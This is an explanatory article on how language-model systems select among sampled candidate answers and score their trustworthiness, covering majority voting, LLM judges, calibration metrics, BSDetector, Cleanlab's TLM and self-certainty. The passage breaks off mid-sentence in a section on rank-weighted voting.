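# How Language Models Choose Among Candidate Answers and Estimate Which to Trust

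## What a selector and a trustworthiness score do

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. It usually draws each token at random from the likely ones, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Many systems make use of this by putting a question to one model several times, or to several models, and returning one of the answers. Each answer is called a candidate, and the rule or model that picks one is called the selector. Selectors often use a trustworthiness score, a number attached to each candidate that should be higher when the candidate is more likely to be correct.

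GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One problem is to find how much food a kennel needs for a week if it keeps three German shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms a day each. The answer is 147 kilograms. Suppose a model answers eight times and gives 147, 56, 147, 21, 147, 49, 56 and 147. GPT-3 models did give the wrong answers 56 and 49 to this problem (56 counts only one dog of each breed). The 21 is an invented mistake that counts only one day's food.

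Returning a single answer now requires producing the eight candidates, scoring them, and picking one. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) describe this set-up in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*: a model samples N solutions to a question, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the selector returns the solution with the highest number. It is useful to treat these steps separately because a system can be good at one and poor at another. Producing at least one correct candidate is often the easy part. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 13.0 percentage points higher than for a single attempt with GPT-6 Astra, and 20.9 points higher with Fable 5.1. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if the selector picks a successful one.

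### Four ways to pick

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that occurs most often. For the kennel that is 147, with four votes against two for 56. Nobody reads the reasoning; a program extracts the final answers and counts them:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, based the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. The model therefore doesn't have to be right most of the time. If 30% of samples are right and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer still wins, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. But if 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, taking more samples only makes that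 answer more likely to win. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, report a case from a multiple-choice benchmark in which three of eight candidates answered A, one F and one J, and the program could read no answer in the other three. The vote returned A, although J was correct. Voting also needs answers that a program can match. In an example from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), a model correctly names an over-the-counter headache drug 18 times, but six replies name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen. A score based on agreement drops to 0.3, compared with 0.9 for a question with the same accuracy but only one right answer.

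In pointwise judging, a model reads one candidate at a time and gives it a score, say from 0 to 100, so judging eight candidates takes eight calls. The main weakness of this method is that candidates often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 chat prompts on such a scale. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of the comparisons between replies to the same prompt were ties. When the top candidates tie, a selector can only pick among them at random. Replacing the score the judge writes with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, partly solves this problem. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that this average was more accurate than the single most likely judgment in 92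 of 120 comparisons.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates at a time and picks the better one, and a further step combines the verdicts. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 comparisons. A knockout tournament like the one in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) takes seven, but one bad verdict can eliminate the correct answer. The order of presentation can also change the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each saw 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to name a winner, swapping the order flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The usual precaution is to ask in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of comparisons. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, as the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*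 (2024) notes.

Listwise judging puts many candidates into one prompt and asks for a ranking, a score for each, or just the best. It takes few calls and lets the judge see where solutions differ, but the prompt gets long. As a compromise, Buvanesh and colleagues randomly split 128 candidates into groups of four, score each group in one call, reshuffle and repeat, then average each candidate's scores. On mathematics and puzzles, the method's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the stronger of two rivals, pointwise scoring and a pairwise tournament. On code, all three methods peaked at about the same accuracy, and groups of eight led to more systematic ranking errors.

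With a strong judge, comparing answers usually works better than scoring them one at a time, but some reported gaps overstate the advantage. On 7,000 pairs of replies, Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 to compare the two replies instead of scoring each separately cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference labels, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a similar jump, from 59.2% to 86.2%, on 500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. The lower figure, however, counts only the pairs in which the judge scoring programs one at a time classified both correctly. That judge recognised 96.4% of the correct programs and 62.2% of the incorrect ones, so most of its failures were pairs in which it accepted both programs as correct. If its verdicts were plain yes or no and a coin toss broke the ties, it would have picked the correct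 program about 79% of the time, which would narrow the gap from 27 points to 7.

On some tasks, comparing candidates jointly works worse than scoring each one separately (pointwise). *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) tested both approaches with fine-tuned scorers. On one candidate-selection task, the best pointwise method scored 62.6% and the best joint method 41.6%, a gap the paper attributes partly to position effects in the joint format. On yes-or-no judgments from a function-calling benchmark, the best joint method scored 75.9% and the best pointwise method 60.9%. Which approach works better also depends on the strength of the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o did better with pairs, while smaller models often did better with one candidate at a time.

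### History, 2021 to 2022

The two oldest methods were both developed on school mathematics problems. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier, a second model that reads one solution and outputs the probability that it is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on the labels. For a new problem they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that answered once. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of including a wrong solution that the verifier wrongly scores highly. In 2022 Wang and colleagues at Google chose the most common final answer instead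 of training a verifier. With 40 samples per question, this raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Those models are long out of date, but their successors still use both methods.

### Coverage, conversion and recovery

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. Conversion is how often the selector returns a correct candidate, counting only the questions where one is present. If the selector must return one of the candidates as it stands, then

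accuracy = coverage × conversion

and Ma and colleagues point out that this is exact, since such a selector cannot be right on a question where every candidate is wrong. Take 100 questions. A correct candidate is present in 80, and the selector is right on 60 of those. Coverage is 80%, conversion is 60/80 = 75%, and accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Of the 40 failures, 20 call for better candidates and 20 for a better selector. (The identity breaks down if the selector writes a new answer of its own. And some of the 20 missed answers may be ones it could not read at all, because of their format.)

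More samples raise coverage, with diminishing returns. If one attempt at a question succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which for p = 0.3 and eight attempts is 94%. The formula holds for a single question, and it misleads if one puts in an average over many. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an average p of one half. The formula would promise 75% coverage from two attempts, but true coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

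An oracle selector is a hypothetical selector that always picks the best candidate present, so its accuracy equals coverage. Real selectors fall short of it by very different amounts. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. At least one attempt was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and their selector, which first filters the candidates and then compares them in pairs, reached 76.4%. That is a conversion of about 97%, so a better selector could add at most 2.6 percentage points. Running the model sixteen times per task raised coverage only to 79.2%.

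Buvanesh and colleagues found more room for better selection. With 128 candidates per question, their best selector levelled off 14.3 points below coverage on average, and paying for more judging did not close the gap. Their explanation starts from a single pair, one correct candidate and one incorrect. Let p now be the chance that the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high. The expected error on the pair is p, which splits into

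$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term p(1−p) is variance, which reflects how much the judge's ranking changes from one run to the next, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. The term p² is squared bias. If the judge ranks the pair wrongly nearly every time, averaging makes the wrong ranking more consistent. The paper estimates that bias grows to 91% to 99% of the ranking error as judging compute increases. Repetition helps a selector that is right a little more often than not on each pair, but these judges evidently fall short of that on many pairs.

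Conversion has a defect as a measure of skill: a selector that guesses can score well if most candidates are correct. Recovery corrects for this. It is the share of the gap between a baseline and the oracle selector that a real selector closes, and Landesberg takes random choice among the candidates as the baseline:

recovery = (selector − guessing) / (oracle − guessing)

In the example of 100 questions, suppose that on average 40% of the candidates are correct. Guessing then gets 40 questions right, the selector 60 and the oracle 80, so recovery is 20/40 = 50%. If 55% of the candidates were correct and the selector still got 60 questions right, recovery would fall to 5/25 = 20%, while conversion would stay at 75%. Recovery is negative if the selector does worse than guessing.

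Not all reported figures use this baseline. Sunkaraneni and colleagues start from a single attempt, which solved 67.0% of their tasks, and get (76.4 − 67.0)/(79.0 − 67.0) = 78.3%. When all candidates come from one model, the choice of baseline should make little difference, because guessing among several samples is much like taking one. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the average quality of up to 40 responses stayed close to that of one response, while the responses a judge selected improved steadily as the number of candidates grew. The two baselines can differ widely when candidates come from several models of unequal strength.

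### Calibration and discrimination

A trustworthiness score can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. It is calibrated if its values are correct as probabilities, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

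$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its scale. The usual measure is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

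Two toy scorers illustrate the difference. Both score the same answers, 60% of which are right. The inflated scorer gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The flat scorer gives 0.6 to every answer.

| | Inflated scorer | Flat scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the answers | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.38 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

A selector that uses the inflated scorer picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, even though the scorer is badly overconfident. The flat scorer is perfectly calibrated but gives the selector no basis for choosing. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that anyone who knows a model's average accuracy can achieve this kind of calibration by reporting that number every time. ECE also depends on the bins. The inflated scorer's ECE is 0.38 if 0.8 and 0.9 fall into separate bins, but 0.26 if they share one. The flat scorer even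 has the better Brier score here, at 0.240 against 0.262. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

The inflated scorer is easy to fix, because any rescaling that keeps the scores in order leaves AUROC unchanged. Changing 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0 makes it perfect, but no relabelling can fix the flat scorer. Real scores show milder versions of both patterns. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well even though their ECE was high. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence with nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043. Agreement among repeated answers separated likely from unlikely successes more than twice as strongly as the confidence the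 model stated in words.

A score can have a high AUROC and still be useless to a selector if the AUROC is computed over answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question. A user could use such a score to see which question to worry about, and a system could use it to decide when to abstain, that is, to return nothing. A selector can't use it, because a selector only chooses between answers to the same question, and here those answers all have the same score.

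The same thing happens with real judges. In Landesberg's chat data, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all prompts, which many teams would accept. Much of that correlation came from prompts whose replies were all good or all poor. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and using the scores to choose the best of four replies achieved 21.0% of the oracle's improvement over random choice.

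A score that ranks answers perfectly within a question can still lead to a wrong choice if the selection rule doesn't suit it. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five answers. Four are the same wrong answer, with a score of 1 each, and the fifth is correct, with a score of 2. Taking the highest score selects the correct answer, but adding up the scores for each distinct answer, a common form of weighted vote, selects the wrong one by 4 to 2.

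## BSDetector: scoring each answer by agreement and self-checking

BSDetector scores an answer based on whether the model gives the same answer on further attempts and whether it judges the answer correct when asked to check it. Chen and Mueller (2023) developed the method at the data-quality company Cleanlab and described it in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*. The name refers to "bad and speculative answers". The method needs no extra training of the model and no token probabilities, so it works on commercial models whose users can only send text and read the reply.

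### How BSDetector computes the score

BSDetector starts with one answer from the model. In the 2023 experiments, the model generated this answer at temperature zero, a setting that makes it choose the most likely token at every step. BSDetector then asks the same model the question five more times at temperature 1, which restores randomness, and tells it to explain its reasoning step by step before answering.

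A second, much smaller model compares each of the five samples with the first answer. This is a natural language inference model, which reads two statements and estimates how likely it is that one implies the other, that they contradict each other, or neither. The similarity s is one minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders of the pair. "The Milky Way" and "our galaxy is the Milky Way" do not contradict each other, so s should be close to 1, although a program that compares the wording would count two different answers. Inference models are less reliable on single words, so Chen and Mueller mix in a second term r, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise:

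$$o_i = 0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i$$

The average of the five values is the agreement score O.

For the self-check, the model sees the question with the proposed answer and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure", after writing a short analysis. A follow-up asks whether it is really sure and offers the same three options. "Correct" counts 1, "incorrect" 0 and "not sure" 0.5, and the average of the two replies is S. Chen and Mueller settled on this format because models that had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 tended to give more than 90 whatever the answer. The self-check is there to catch a mistake that the model makes every time, which agreement can't reveal. The final score is

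$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

The paper advises using a value above 0.7 if one has more trust in the model's self-checks. This must be a mistake, because a higher value gives the self-checks less weight. Scoring one answer takes seven further calls to the model, plus the inference model, which takes negligible compute.

### Choosing the highest-scoring candidate

To improve answers, BSDetector samples several candidates, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. It uses the same five step-by-step samples to score every candidate, so it only has to repeat the self-checks for each one.

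Suppose the five samples are 42, 42, 42, 36 and 36, and the inference model correctly identifies which of them agree. When the language model checks the answers, it marks 42 as uncertain but marks 36 as correct both times.

| | Candidate 42 | Candidate 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement O | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Self-check S | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score 0.7 O + 0.3 S | 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57 | 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58 |

Majority vote returns 42 and BSDetector returns 36. The weights limit how often the two methods can disagree. Each of the five votes adds 0.14 to an answer's final score, and a difference in self-checks can add at most 0.30. The self-checks can therefore overturn a lead of one vote. They can overturn a lead of two only if the model rejects the leading answer twice and accepts the other twice, and they can't overturn a lead of three. If all five samples give the same wrong answer, that answer scores at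 least 0.7 even if the model rejects it twice, and no other answer can score more than 0.3.

These limits assume a perfect inference model. If the model gave 42 and 36 only a 50% chance of contradicting each other, the one-vote lead would shrink from 0.14 to 0.084, and the self-check would decide more cases than you would expect from the weights.

### The 2023 results

Chen and Mueller tested two OpenAI models on four benchmarks: GSM8K, the simpler word problems of SVAMP, the multiple-choice commonsense questions of CSQA, and the free-text questions of TriviaQA. The table below shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stronger model. The first three columns of figures are AUROC, and the last two are the accuracy of a single temperature-zero answer and of the highest-scoring answer out of five.

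| Benchmark | Plain agreement | Self-check alone | BSDetector | One answer | Best-scoring of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 47.47% | 69.44% |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 75.30% | 82.00% |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 72.72% | 73.22% |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 73.50% | 76.00% |

The combined score has the highest AUROC on every benchmark, including CSQA, where the self-check alone did no better than chance. The comparison with "plain agreement" doesn't show which component is responsible, because plain agreement lacks the self-check, the step-by-step prompt and the exact-match term. When Chen and Mueller removed only the step-by-step prompt, BSDetector's AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.951 to 0.837, almost exactly what the self-check achieved alone. Agreement evidently added little on these problems unless the model reasoned before answering.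 The paper doesn't test BSDetector with only the self-check removed, so the self-check's own contribution is unknown.

The gains in accuracy range from 22 points on GSM8K to half a point on CSQA, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.769 on CSQA. That AUROC covers only one answer per question, so it doesn't measure how well the score ranks answers to the same question. Even a good score can't help much when correct candidates are rare. Text-Davinci-003, the weaker model, had an AUROC of 0.867 on GSM8K, but selection raised its accuracy only from 12.50% to 16.83%.

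Chen and Mueller estimate that selection takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. Whether the gain justifies the extra computation depends on how selection compares with a majority vote over the same samples, but the paper's baseline is one temperature-zero answer. Voting alone had already raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points in 2022. The baseline prompt also omitted the step-by-step instruction, while the samples used to decide between candidates did reason step by step. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from the reasoning, which a single call could have supplied. The table is good evidence that the whole procedure beats one quick answer from a 2023 model, but it doesn't show how much the score adds to a majority vote.

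Chen and Mueller also used BSDetector to score GPT-4's verdicts on whether Text-Davinci-003 had answered trivia questions correctly. These verdicts were right 83.67% of the time. Sending the verdicts with the lowest BSDetector scores to a human improved the marking more than sending the same number chosen at random.

### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

The direct predecessor of the self-check is P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability the model assigned to "true" as the score. They also tried showing the model other candidate answers first. A probability can distinguish more levels of confidence than the average of BSDetector's two verdicts, which can take only five values, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo API did not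 return probabilities in 2023.

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of asking a model to evaluate its own answers. Both start with four sampled answers. For the question "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?", these might include "They will grow in your stomach" and "They will be digested and pass through you". In Sample and Eval, which is close to P(True), the prompt shows the model one answer at a time, and the answer's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes, correct". In Sample and Select, the prompt lists all four answers as options A to D, and the method selects the option whose letter has the highest probability.

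Sample and Select has three weaknesses. The probabilities depend on the order of the options, which Ren and colleagues corrected by shuffling and averaging. If two options are correct, they share the probability and both look doubtful. If all four are wrong, the model must still pick one, so Ren and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option and trusted the chosen answer less when that option received more probability. A hybrid method picks an answer with Sample and Select, scores it with Sample and Eval, and subtracts the probability of "None of the above".

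They tested these methods with Google's PaLM-2 Large on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model, whose grades match those of human raters 90% to 95% of the time, graded the answers.

| Method | Accuracy of the chosen answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 52.75% | 0.501 |
| Sample and Select | 58.26% | 0.532 |
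| Sample and Select with "None of the above" | 58.13% | 0.726 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12% | 0.738 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.14% | 0.753 |

All four self-evaluation methods chose answers about equally well, given that a difference of one percentage point is only eight questions. But their scores differed widely in how well they indicated which answers to trust. The probability the model assigns to an answer's letter is a usable guide to which of four answers is best, but it depends on the other three, so it is a weak guide to whether the best one is right. Showing the model the other candidates during Sample and Eval also lowered AUROC, from 0.738 to 0.688.

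The results for GPT-3 were different. Sample and Select chose correctly on 72.24% of questions and Sample and Eval on 67.83%, so showing the model the candidates side by side helped. But no method that Ren and colleagues could run on GPT-3 reached an AUROC of 0.52. They could not run the versions with "None of the above" because the interface showed probabilities for only five tokens. How well a model's scores separate its true answers from its false ones evidently depends a great deal on the model.

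### Measuring agreement between free-text answers

For answers in ordinary prose, BSDetector's agreement score depends on how well it recognises that two answers mean the same thing. Chen and Mueller compared their method, which combines an inference model with exact matching, with simpler measures. On TriviaQA it did much better than word overlap (the number of words two answers share divided by the number in either), with an AUROC of 0.817 against 0.650. On CSQA, where answers are short and come from a fixed list, it did worse than word overlap, at 0.769 against 0.857. The inference model is probably the reason, since removing the exact-match term lowered the CSQA result further, to 0.727.

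Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, collected the main alternatives. One turns each answer into a vector with an embedding model and measures the angle between the vectors, which catches paraphrases. Another is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. It puts answers that imply each other into one group and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, where P(C) is the share of answers in group C:

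$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if all the sampled answers mean the same thing and highest if no two do. For the samples 42, 42, 42, 36 and 36, it is 0.67, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five answers. This is a single value for the whole question, so a system can use it to decide when to abstain but not to rank 42 against 36. BSDetector's agreement score can rank them because it compares the samples with one particular answer.

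In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, agreement measures based on natural language inference usually performed best, though the ranking varied by benchmark. For example, the measure based on the angle between vectors did well on school science questions but poorly on questions about obscure facts.

### Agreement against self-report since 2023

Later work on conventional models mostly finds that agreement works better than self-report. Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and drew 15 extra samples per question. With Gemini 1.0 Pro on SVAMP, a score based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best self-check had only 0.51. The comparison somewhat disadvantages self-checking, because Bouchard and Chauhan asked the model once and forbade any explanation. BSDetector asks twice and has the model write an analysis first, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.839 that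 way on the same benchmark. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* also found that agreement beat both P(True)-style scores and stated confidence on average, with a clear benefit from as few as three to five samples.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* looks more closely at what agreement is better at. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

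Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the accuracy of answers with a given score differs from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, so it is the same for every scoring method. On 842 questions with both signals available, 28% of the answers were right, which makes uncertainty 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20.

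| | Agreement among ten samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.070 | 0.037 |
| Reliability | 0.0081 | 0.0017 |
| Resolution | 0.0637 | 0.0316 |
| Brier score | 0.1465 | 0.1713 |

Agreement is worse calibrated than stated confidence but has 2.02 times the resolution. Its reliability is about 0.006 worse and its resolution is 0.032 better, so it has the better Brier score. Stated confidence got its low ECE by staying close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, it never rose above 0.5 after calibration. All the models were Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the resolution ratio may not hold for larger ones.

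The same experiments support Chen and Mueller's distrust of numerical ratings. Of 15,000 replies on a scale from 0 to 100, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet on 26.8% of those questions, the models chose to pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Confidence expressed in words correlated only weakly with confidence expressed in numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.13. A self-check with three verbal options is therefore not a neutral measure of what the model knows either, and different wording might well change S.

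Self-reported confidence does better with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. Each sample included a confidence score from 0 to 100. They averaged the scores of the samples that gave the majority answer, then combined that average with agreement, weighting the two equally. They measured performance by average AUROC.

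| | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other STEM subjects | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Using both signals with two samples worked better than using either one with eight, which is the best support so far for BSDetector's basic idea. A likely reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. There were exceptions to these averages. With eight samples, agreement was well ahead on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817), and on law (0.668 against 0.594).

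However, Del and colleagues scored only the majority answer. Users can see from the combined score that this answer may be wrong, but the score is never used to choose a different one. The result therefore doesn't show whether a self-check should change the answer from 42 to 36. Testing that would require comparing BSDetector's choices with the majority vote's on the questions where they differ.

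Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in all. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every condition, but ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, did worst. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step prompting reached that level of agreement less often, and its majority answer was then wrong 28% of the time. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, though the data do not establish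 the cause.

Ding has little evidence on whether self-report fills this gap. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), with margins of error too wide to rank them. Compared with agreement alone, averaging the three did not raise the correlation (0.30), but it cut ECE from 0.30 to 0.13.

### The Trustworthy Language Model

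Cleanlab developed BSDetector into a commercial service, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). It runs on top of another company's model and gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. Besides agreement and self-checks, the score can use token probabilities when the underlying model provides them.

The published performance figures for the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) come from its maker. Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* that TLM's scores, using GPT-4, had an AUROC of 0.994 on GSM8K, against 0.868 when GPT-4 rated its own answers. On a task of diagnosing illnesses from symptoms, the AUROCs were 0.711 and 0.654. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate raised accuracy from 46.5% to 55.6% on GSM8K, and by one point or less on the other four benchmarks.

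Like the 2023 comparisons, these include neither majority vote nor agreement on its own. The GSM8K baseline is also suspiciously low. PaLM-540B, an older model, got 56.5% with a single step-by-step answer, so GPT-4 presumably had to answer without working the problem out. Athalye and colleagues also state that TLM cuts the error rate by up to 27% for GPT-4o and up to 34% for GPT-4o mini. These figures are best read as the most favourable cases, although Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* repeats both without the "up to".

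The settings in Cleanlab's documentation for TLM closely follow BSDetector's structure. Users can set the number of candidate answers, the number of samples used to measure agreement, the similarity measure, and whether the model checks its own answer. By default, TLM draws eight samples to measure agreement but generates only one candidate, so it scores that answer without choosing among alternatives. The most expensive preset compares six candidates.

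Cleanlab regards scores below 0.7 as low and scores above 0.9 as high, but advises customers to set thresholds separately for each application. In one example from Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* guide, a low score of 0.245 flagged a wrong answer from the underlying model, which had added 57,834,849 and 38,833,747 and was off by exactly 100. Another answer in the guide, that police violate the Fourth Amendment if they put a GPS tracker on a car without a warrant, was correct but scored only 0.765. Cleanlab explains that correct answers can score low if the model would probably get similar questions wrong.

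In December 2025 Cleanlab opened a public code repository for TLM under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, 2025). According to Cleanlab's *Quickstart*, users run this version with their own key to a model provider. A month later the career network Handshake acquired Cleanlab. In *Letter from the CEO*, Cleanlab's chief executive, Northcutt (2026), announced that the team would focus on producing data for training frontier models.

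## Self-certainty and DeepConf: reading confidence from token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. If a few tokens get nearly all the probability, the model is in one sense sure how the text should continue. The model computes these probabilities anyway while it answers, so a selector can turn them into a trustworthiness score without a second model or BSDetector's seven extra calls.

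The simplest score averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, so low perplexity means the model gave its own wording a high probability.

### Self-certainty

In 2025 Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the whole distribution at each step instead of only the chosen token:

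$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_i(j)\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_i(j) is the probability of token j at step i. The score is 0 if every token is equally likely at every step, and it rises as the distributions become less uniform.

Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in this average, so the score depends heavily on how small the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 give a higher score, 2.42, even though two tokens are equally likely. High self-certainty therefore doesn't always mean that the model favours one continuation.

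In Kang and colleagues' tests, self-certainty still separated right from wrong answers better than perplexity did. In one example, two solutions reach the equation x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One wrongly factors it as (x − 4)(x − 4), and the other applies the quadratic formula. Self-certainty is 14.49 for the wrong continuation and 17.02 for the right one. Perplexity slightly favours the wrong continuation, at 1.18 compared with 1.21 for the right one.

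This is partly because perplexity tended to fall as answers got longer. Choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity also favoured replies that contained no answer, often because the model had started repeating itself, and repeated text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. Self-certainty hardly varied with length and gave those replies lower scores. The table shows how often each selector chose a correct answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, with candidates from Llama 3.1 8B.

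| Selector | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 53.34% | 51.96% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.63% | 56.70% |
| Majority vote | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank (p = 1.2) | 58.86% | 64.10% |

Choosing answers by self-certainty becomes more accurate with more candidates, while choosing by perplexity becomes less accurate, but a majority vote easily beats both. Self-certainty on its own is more useful for tasks where a program can't count matching answers. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, picking the most certain of 64 programs raised accuracy from 18.14% to 21.90% for Llama and from 52.12% to 55.43% for the larger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

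### Weighting votes by rank

The last row of the table combines self-certainty with voting. Kang and colleagues rank the N candidates by self-certainty, give the candidate at rank r a weight of

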